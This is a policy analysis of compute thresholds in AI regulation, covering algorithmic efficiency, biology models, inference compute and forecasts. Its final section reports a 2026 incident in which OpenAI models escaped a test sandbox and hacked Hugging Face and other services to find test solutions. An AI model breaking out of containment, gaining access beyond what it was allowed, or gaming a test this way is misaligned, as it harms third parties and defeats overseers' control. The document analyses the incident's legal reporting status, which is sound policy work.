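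Both rates come from published estimates. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate of about threefold a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale by fitting 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale uses no information about compute, so researchers can compare the compute needed to reach the same score in different years. GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, scored 1.66 on this scale, slightly above the 1.60 of the original GPT-4 from March 2023. But OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, and such secrecy makes g hard to measure.

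President Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. By the same formula, a capability that would have taken that much compute then would take about 3 × 10^24 operations now at g = 3, or about 4 × 10^23 at g = 6. California adopted the same threshold almost two years after the order.

Chips have also become cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two trends into "compute efficiency", the performance a developer gets for a given amount of money. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify images in a standard test set with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, a fall of almost fourfold a year. If a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million and the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same capability would cost about $5.6 million after two years at g = 3 and about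 $1.4 million at g = 6.

A single value of g is a simplification, because progress differs between abilities and between ways of measuring it. METR estimated that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Measures of what the models could do showed no comparable acceleration, and researchers disagree on why. A regulator who calculated g from loss could therefore get a very different value from one who used test results.

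### Chinchilla, a better way to spend the same compute

A 2022 DeepMind paper shows how a published finding can raise efficiency. By the 6ND formula, a developer can use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. DeepMind's earlier language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 5.0 × 10^23 operations.

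In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find which combination of parameters and training tokens gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. By that standard, the largest models of the time were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

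DeepMind tested this conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, close to Gopher's total. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, which was more than seven points above Gopher. It was cheaper to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

Training Chinchilla took about 6% of the compute that the EU sets as its threshold for systemic risk, so the model would have fallen below both that threshold and California's. The finding was more important than the model, because DeepMind did not release Chinchilla's weights, but anyone who read the paper could apply the new ratio of tokens to parameters. A reviewer checking the paper for dangerous content would have found advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data.

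### The cost of finding better methods

A compute threshold for training would also cover much of the research into such methods if discovering them took as much compute as training frontier models. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, examined how much compute that research needs.

Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Both companies had described their training in detail, and both models were among the best with open weights when they came out. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper and added up the results. The total for the transformer paper was about 4 × 10^19 operations, including 2.3 × 10^19 for its largest model. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips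 the researchers used.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations used in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Processes all positions in a text at once | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Avoids storing duplicate copies of training data structures across chips | Negligible |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Makes the transformer's comparison of tokens faster and less demanding of memory | 6.2 × 10^20 |
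| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance model size and training text | 1.05 × 10^23 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10^23 |

Of the 36 innovations on the list, multi-token prediction used the most compute, but its total was less than 4% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Nine of the innovations used almost no compute. Many of these nine give mathematically identical results more efficiently, so researchers can test them with a short run on many chips instead of training a whole model.

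Companies produced 29 of the innovations and universities seven. The oldest is a 2014 technique for programming graphics chips, published three years before the transformer. It would have been hard to recognize as a contribution to powerful language models. So would most of the others, which concern topics such as number formats and memory use.

Barnett then asked how many innovations would have been possible if a government had capped the compute available to researchers. One cap would have limited total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, thousands of times less than the EU's threshold. The other would have limited researchers to the speed of eight H100 chips. Under either cap, researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations.

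A hardware cap also limits total compute only loosely, because researchers can run the same chips for longer. At 50% utilisation, eight H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^23 operations in a year, more than the total used for most of the 36 innovations. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though they might work alongside other measures.

The catalogue counts only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each method. It leaves out failed attempts, earlier work and later tests on larger models, which may have used far more compute. It also leaves out secret methods and everything that improves a model after pre-training. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would have had good reason to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

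A cap could also slow discoveries without making them impossible. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, if labour stays the same and compute falls to a tenth, progress falls to about 35% of its previous pace. This fits with Barnett's finding, since researchers could still reach half of the innovations but take much longer to find them.

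Algorithmic research is also using more compute. Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation would take 10^24 operations, and a cap at that level might start to slow progress.

### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, which makes the disclosure among the clearest evidence that a fixed compute threshold can become outdated. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

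When Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 operations in 2023, no publicly known model had reached it, and it seemed to single out the next generation. Three years later, a model can be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model" under California's SB 53.

In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, may well have exceeded the threshold. Nesov also gives a hypothetical example. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods developed since then are three times as efficient, a model of the same quality would now take 10^26. The figures are guesses, but they show how a threefold gain in efficiency could bring a model as good as Fable 5.0 down to California's threshold.

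backslashN was concerned about Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement under which algorithmic advances would be public. Its reasoning was that publication would be safe because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to make dangerous use of the advances. If frontier models take less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter drew the conclusion that secret projects would be easier and that a pause in AI development could not last as long.

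It is less clear how much of Anthropic's efficiency comes from published papers. The company keeps many of its methods secret, and a secret method lowers the compute needed only for the developer that has it. A regulator can deal with that by watching a handful of companies. Published methods are harder to deal with because they lower the compute needed for every developer, including ones that no regulator has heard of.

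### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every model size. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate put the efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, but when they removed important innovations one at a time in small experiments, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the difference came from methods that help more as models get bigger, above all the change from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer.

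Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might be only 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model in a training run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in one of 10^25. A large company that adopted it could then use 10^25 operations to train a model that used to take 4 × 10^25, while a small group with 10^20 would gain little.

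This affects how people measure g. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, so the gain appears to be a little over threefold. But if the company used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, which is a 2.5-fold gain.

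Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips, and thinks the difference between algorithmic gains in large and small training runs has little effect on the answer. That difference may matter more for a compute threshold. A capability falls below the threshold when someone can reproduce it with less compute, so the gain that matters is the one at that smaller scale. If many gains are smaller in smaller runs, the compute needed for a capability will take longer to fall from 10^26 operations to 10^24 than the formula predicts from measurements at the frontier.

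Some recent experiments suggest that progress is slower at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public text dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text. At 10^19 operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would take more than three and a half years to fall to a tenth.

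Such small models are a poor guide to frontier models, and the experiments leave out reinforcement learning and any method that companies kept secret. Still, the experiments give a reason to doubt that small developers benefit from sixfold gains every year. Most of the gain came from better collections of text, which also complicates any attempt to keep a threshold up to date by controlling papers about algorithms.

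### Why large developers still get there first

Even if methods improve equally for everyone, the companies with the most compute stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues explain this with two effects. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The "performance effect" is that the same money buys better performance over time, which also benefits the companies that spend the most.

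Suppose one company trains its models with 10^26 operations and another with 10^25, using the same methods. If g is 6, the smaller company will reach the larger one's present level in about 15 months. By then the larger company will have a model that would take 10^27 operations with today's methods. It will still have a tenfold lead in compute and will reach each new capability about 15 months before its rival. If g is 3, the delay is about 25 months.

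A dangerous capability that depends on high performance will therefore probably appear first in a model from one of the largest developers. This is a good argument for compute thresholds even if they go out of date, because a government that supervises those developers can learn about the danger before many others can reproduce it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments use the interval to develop defences, share information with the companies or restrict the spread of a particularly dangerous capability. They think oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

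The length of that interval depends on g. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the warning time without reducing the leader's compute advantage. If methods became ten times as efficient every year, a rate Davidson has heard rumoured, the tenfold lead would give only a year of warning.

In practice, the largest companies have also lengthened the interval by increasing their spending faster than others and developing their own methods. It shrinks to almost nothing if the leader puts its model's weights online. Pilz and colleagues also point out that extra performance is sometimes of little use. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the developer with the most compute has hardly any advantage at this task.

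Some dangers may have a similar ceiling. If a model can already guide a beginner through making a pathogen, it does not become safer because someone else has a better model. The leading developer might use its better model for defence, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before criminals exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may heavily favour the attacker, in which case having the better model would not be enough.

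### Which way to move the threshold

Both the EU and California have procedures for changing an outdated threshold. Before they choose a new number, they need to decide what the threshold is for, because two reasonable aims can require opposite changes.

If the aim is to keep covering a fixed danger, such as the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, it has to rise with the compute that leading developers use. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, which is fourfold a year. With that growth rate and g = 3, a threshold of 10^26 would have to move as follows:

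| Aim | Formula for the threshold | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Keep covering a fixed danger | 10^26 / 3^t | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Keep covering only the leaders | 10^26 × 4^t | 1.6 × 10^27 |

The two thresholds would differ by a factor of 144 after two years. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would then miss models that acquired the dangerous capability with less compute and catch models that are no longer near the frontier.

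David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues for a high threshold. He puts leading models at about 10^27 operations and says that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 could raise costs for smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In an October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

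Sacks is right that a fixed threshold reaches smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If prices halve every two years, a run of 10^25 operations that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about $3.5 million now. But the same compute also produces better models as algorithms improve. With efficiency gains of three- to sixfold a year, 10^25 operations today can do what took between 9 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^26 two years ago. A startup above the threshold may be far from today's frontier and still have a model that would have been close to the frontier in 2024. Whether it should have extra duties depends on whether models at that level are dangerous, not on how far the startup is behind the leaders.

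Kaplan's figures also complicate the case for raising the threshold. The threshold has to rise only if leading developers keep using more compute, and some of Anthropic's leading models used fewer than 10^26 operations. California might therefore have to lower its threshold even if it wanted to cover only frontier models.

The EU AI Act leans towards tracking the most advanced models, since it defines high-impact capabilities relative to them. SB 53 measures catastrophic risk in deaths, injuries and damage, and this measure does not change as models improve. That is a reason for California to lower its compute threshold over time, but the law does not specify whether the state's Department of Technology should track the most advanced models or a fixed level of risk.

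Whichever aim a regulator chooses, the threshold will lag behind algorithmic progress. The Commission may need half a year to bring a new threshold into force after adopting it, and in that time the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 1.7 at g = 3 or 2.4 at g = 6. California's yearly review is slower. A law could instead lower the threshold automatically every year, but it would need a value for g. If the legislature assumed 3 and the true figure was 6, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

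A lower threshold also covers more developers. At least 201 models had passed 10^23 operations by 2025. If a regulator lowered the threshold to that level to keep covering the same dangerous capability, many of the models above it would be harmless, because their developers had used older methods or poorer data and so had got less capability from the same compute.

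## Which models a compute threshold misses and which it wrongly includes

Even a new compute threshold would misclassify some models. When the threshold is a first filter before testing, missing a dangerous model has very different consequences from including a harmless one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 1,000 models in a year and ten are dangerous. Fifty models exceed the threshold, including eight of the dangerous ones, so the threshold misses two dangerous models and wrongly includes 42 harmless ones. If later tests detect 90% of the dangerous models above the threshold, the regulator finds 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of all ten. Perfect tests would clear all 42 harmless models but raise the detection rate only to 80%. Better testing, which somebody has to pay for, can correct wrong inclusions but can't find the dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody tests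 them.

### Specialised models and the biology threshold

A compute threshold is most likely to miss specialised models, especially in biology. Proteins and DNA are chains of chemical units that scientists write as strings of letters. Developers can train a model to predict missing letters, much as they train a language model on text. The model can help scientists design drugs and enzymes, but people worry that it could also help someone design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. Heim and Koessler estimate that specialised biological tools take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. When Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, it found none in biology.

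President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", because such models would have stayed far below its general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

Developers soon passed the threshold of 10^23 operations. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, noted that the protein model xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it about sixfold and that many other models were within a factor of ten of it. In June 2024, EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model whose largest version took about 10^24 operations to train. Evo 2, a DNA model that the nonprofit Arc Institute released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the 6ND formula, its training took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 22 times the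 threshold. President Trump had revoked the order by then, but it might not have covered Evo 2 anyway, because only companies had to report models.

Hooker thought the threshold might be too low, since the models above it did not seem decidedly riskier than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether biological models should have a compute threshold at all. Researchers had little evidence on how these models improve with compute, and data quality seemed to matter much more than it does for general-purpose models. The choice of training data can also affect how dangerous a model is. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. This may have made the model considerably safer, but it would hardly change the number of operations used to train it.

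A threshold as low as 10^23 operations no longer excludes small groups. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of that size costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories can afford.

The word "primarily" also excludes some relevant models. Hooker took it to mean at least half of the training data, which would exclude Galactica, a scientific language model that can also work with biological sequences. Any reasonable reading would exclude a large general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations, 2% of them on biological sequences, even though that 2% comes to 2 × 10^23 operations, twice the biology threshold. A rule could instead count the compute used on biological data, if developers tracked it.

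Order 14110 set a separate threshold for biology but not for chemistry or for finding software flaws, although its definition of a dangerous model mentioned both chemical weapons and cyberattacks. To add thresholds for these fields, officials would have had to decide which data belong to each field and how danger in that field grows with compute. Setting a threshold for each field also requires deciding which fields are dangerous, as a reviewer of research papers would have to do, so it brings back part of the scoping problem that compute was supposed to avoid. Scoping is easier for models than for papers, at least in biology, because protein and DNA sequences are easy to recognise in a training set.

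Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has a biology threshold. Lowering their existing compute thresholds would not bring a model like Evo 2 under either law, because both apply those thresholds only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's indicator for such models requires them to generate language, images or video, and Evo 2 generates DNA.

### Capability that a training count leaves out

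A general-purpose model can also be more capable than its training compute suggests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses how a model can gain capability by reasoning for longer when in use and by learning from a stronger model. Access to tools can have the same effect.

A model can work through a problem in steps before it answers, or try many times and keep the best attempt. Developers call the computing used for this inference compute. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 5% of the time, and a program can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

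1 − 0.95^n

which is 92% for 50 attempts. If the model has 100 billion parameters and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, all 50 attempts take about 10^17 operations. That is a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold, and the EU doesn't count any of it.

The training count includes part of what makes long reasoning work, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason well, and both the EU and California count it. But it is much harder to relate training compute to ability for these models. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many closed language models from their test scores, but not that of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, because their scores also reflect the compute they use while answering. It thinks the smaller versions, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, probably took less than 10^25 operations to train.

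Adding inference compute to the total would be a poor solution because the sum would mostly measure the number of customers. A single answer takes very little compute, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a widely used system can use several orders of magnitude more compute answering questions than its developer used to train it. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators choose a threshold based on the finished product, such as ChatGPT, instead of the bare model behind it. They also suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten for improvements that developers discover later. Lowering the threshold by that much would miss fewer dangerous models but include many more harmless ones.

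Distillation leaves a different gap, since the European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model. Two remedies that have come up in California and New York would narrow it: counting the teacher's compute or counting the cost of distillation. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the American law firm Fenwick, points to another remedy already in the EU AI Act. Under the Act, a student model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can still be a model with systemic risk if benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities.

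The EU's remedy is better targeted than adding the frontier model's compute to that of a small model trained on its outputs. If a company trained a small model on a frontier model's summaries of emails, adding the compute would bring the small model into scope even though it can only summarise emails. Benchmarks would show how limited the small model is, provided that somebody has a reason to test it.

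Tools can make a model more capable without any extra training. A model with a search engine can read about a software flaw that someone discovered yesterday, and a model that accepts long texts can consult a whole textbook while it answers. Google's Gemini could take in two million tokens in 2024. Developers also combine several models in one product, and Hooker complained that no rule explained whether the threshold applied to each model or to the whole system. Adding up the compute of all the models would help only a little, since a search engine would add nothing to the total. Testing a model with the tools its users will have is more informative, and the European Commission can already consider tools when it designates a model.

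### How many models the thresholds include

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries. Epoch AI couldn't rule out that another 22 models also reached that level. Epoch AI counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one entry, so the number of products is larger.

Some of the 33 models look like false positives. Epoch AI thinks three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, probably exceeded the threshold, though it labels these entries speculative. People can misuse video generators for impersonation, but these models are unlikely to help a beginner make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Under the Commission's guidelines, a text-to-video model still normally counts as general-purpose, so the law would presume that one trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

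Hooker also points out that a multilingual model needs more compute than a single-language model to perform as well in each language, so a compute threshold may penalise developers who serve speakers of smaller languages. That would be an odd result in the EU, which has 24 official languages.

For some models, nobody outside the company can tell whether training compute exceeded the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It checked the method on models whose compute it knew, including Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train. The estimate from test scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold of 10^25.

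The number of models above a fixed threshold will grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many there will be by the end of 2028. They projected how much compute developers would use for training each year, divided it between large and small training runs according to past patterns, and counted the runs above each threshold.

| Threshold | Forecast | Median |
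|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028 | 165 |
| 10^26 operations | 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028 | 81 |
| A tenth of the largest training run so far | New models each year, 2025–2028 | 14 to 16 |

The number of new models above each fixed threshold also rises every year, which Kumar and Manning warn could strain regulators and burden more and more developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecast that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80. By its estimate, the first was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The central forecast assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year.

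The forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP may turn out too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the company's 2026 models stayed below that level, some of them well below, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, now looks doubtful.

A forecast of how many models will exceed a threshold does not show how many will be wrongly included. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train models with dangerous capabilities, many of the 165 models may deserve a closer look, and the regulator's extra work would not be wasted.

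A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would keep the number of models manageable, but it would misclassify some models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold in mid-2025 would have been 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate reach that level. The threshold would include Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, at 5 × 10^25, but exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much better model from 2025, at 3.4 × 10^25. One company could also unintentionally change its competitors' duties by training a model with ten times as much compute as any before, because the threshold would rise tenfold and most of its rivals' models would fall out of scope.

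### Hooker's case against compute

Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when the essay came out in July 2024, called compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker first observes that bigger models are often worse than smaller ones. Llama-3 8B, with eight billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits better data and training methods.

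These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare parameter counts, while the laws' thresholds are set in training operations. By the 6ND formula, training a model with eight billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, the same as training a model with 176 billion parameters on 680 billion tokens. A small model that outperforms a large one may therefore have used as much compute, or more.

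Hooker's more damaging point is that researchers can forecast fairly well how a model's loss falls with more compute, but not which abilities it will gain. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and then scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, which counts a nearly right answer as wrong. Either way, nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and Hooker noted that no government had explained why it chose its number.

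Hooker also objected that, under a compute threshold, two models trained with the same compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. This objection is less persuasive, because people can get around safety training or remove it.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay raises relevant problems but misjudges the thresholds' purpose. They argued that a first filter only has to be easy to apply and roughly right. They compared it with ecological assessments by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and study the risk closely only if it does. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was among the best models, added that the most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in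 such models first.

If the threshold only decides who has to run tests, it doesn't need to mark the exact point at which models become dangerous, which answers the complaint about unexplained numbers. Most false positives are also acceptable, as long as the duties are light. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* similarly argued that compute thresholds were fine for getting a few large companies to talk to the government about safety, but probably ineffective for any rule that imposed real costs.

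The reply is much less convincing about false negatives. A compute threshold would miss few enough dangerous models only if Transformer is right that the best models are the ones with the most compute, and the evidence for that claim has weakened. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a quarter of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, a model from early 2025.

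Hooker was right that a fixed threshold would miss models that deserve scrutiny. For example, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Hooker was also right that developers would find large gains outside pre-training. OpenAI released o1 two months after Hooker's essay, and o1's successor, o3, outscored GPT-4.5 despite weaker pre-training. Heim and Koessler had expected improvements after pre-training to be incremental.

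Hooker's other predictions have been less accurate. Hooker feared that thresholds might become "decorative" because they applied to almost no existing models. That was true of the 10^26 threshold in 2024, but within a year Epoch AI had found 33 models above the EU's threshold. Hooker also warned that vague definitions would make operation counts easy to manipulate, but the European Commission has since settled many of the details, including how to count synthetic data. Finally, Hooker suggested that the next big gain in efficiency would need an entirely different network design. Efficiency has improved enormously since then, though most large language models still use the transformer.

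Instead of a compute threshold, Hooker proposed that regulators examine the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several measures chosen for the risks that concern them. The EU similarly sets its poverty line at 60% of median income, so that it moves as wages grow. An index would catch some capable models that took little compute. But the number of models examined would depend on what counts as a model. The top 5% of 200 newly trained models is 10 models, but it becomes 210 if the regulator also counts 4,000 fine-tuned versions. A developer also couldn't know before training whether its model would be in the top 5%, since that depends on what other developers release that year.

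## The 2026 Hugging Face incident and the proposed repairs

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weights models and datasets. OpenAI apparently did not have to report this under California's SB 53, but did under the EU AI Act. The wording of SB 53 suggests that the reason is its definition of a reportable incident, though McCandlish, of Anthropic, blamed California's reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold. The difference matters because several of the proposed repairs would change or replace that threshold.

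OpenAI had been using the ExploitGym test to measure how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and kept the models in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got online anyway and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's solutions. Nobody appears to have told them to do this. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agent as its own.

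One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and deactivated after the incident. OpenAI later found that the models had also got into accounts on four other online services. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### Why SB 53 did not clearly apply

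California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This threshold concerns the seriousness of the incident, not the compute used to train the models. The legal position is less certain, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude only that the law arguably did not apply.

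SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone takes, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring

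The intrusion injured nobody and fell far short of the 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. That rules out the first three. A layperson would probably call the incident a loss of control, but the law counts a loss of control only if somebody is hurt.

The fourth kind also requires that the deception happen outside a test designed to elicit it and that it show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion arguably meets the condition about testing, because OpenAI was testing for hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. They are less sure that the models deceived OpenAI, since the models may have used every available means to solve the task without trying to hide what they were doing. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited financial damage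 is far less serious than mass casualties.

Compute could still have mattered, because all four kinds of incident involve a frontier model. SB 53 would therefore not cover a break-in by models that each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. OpenAI does not appear to have published the training compute of either model, and McCandlish may be right that at least one was below the threshold. But Arnold and Llerena treat both as frontier models and still doubt that OpenAI had to report, so lowering the threshold to 10^25, or even to zero, would not have resolved their doubts.

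The fact that the prototype was unreleased probably made no difference to the duty to report. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's own development and use of a model, and the incident rules don't depend on release. But it did limit what the public could know beforehand, because OpenAI would not have had to publish a transparency report on a prototype that stayed inside the company.

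The vetoed SB 1047 had the same compute threshold but defined a safety incident more broadly. Its definition covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face intrusion fits both descriptions, though OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that it demonstrably increased that risk. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower one.

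The legislature's findings, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, give a good reason for early reports, which is that they help the government respond if advanced capabilities emerge that may threaten the public. But the definition of an incident mostly requires that somebody has already been hurt. The California Department of Technology's annual review is unlikely to correct this, because its remit in the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* does not include that definition.

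### Why the EU rule applied

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the intrusion was reportable in the EU and notes that OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about it. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Code of Practice, which details this requirement, counts major cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity. An incident can be reportable even if nobody is killed or injured, and a regulator doesn't have to establish whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

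The Code's duties also apply throughout a model's life, including before deployment, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out.

| Possible explanation | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Models need more than 10^26 operations, and OpenAI's figures are secret | More than 10^25 operations is enough |
| Type of incident | Requires injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Serious cyberattacks count under the Code |
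| Unreleased model | Probably irrelevant to incident reports | Could matter if no released model is involved |

The type of incident best explains the different results. Compute would explain them only if training each model took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. That is possible, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

Unreleased models are a bigger problem for the EU than for California, because the AI Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI described only one of its two models, the prototype, as unreleased. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the Act didn't apply to it. Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable, and an attack by a purely internal model is a likely example.

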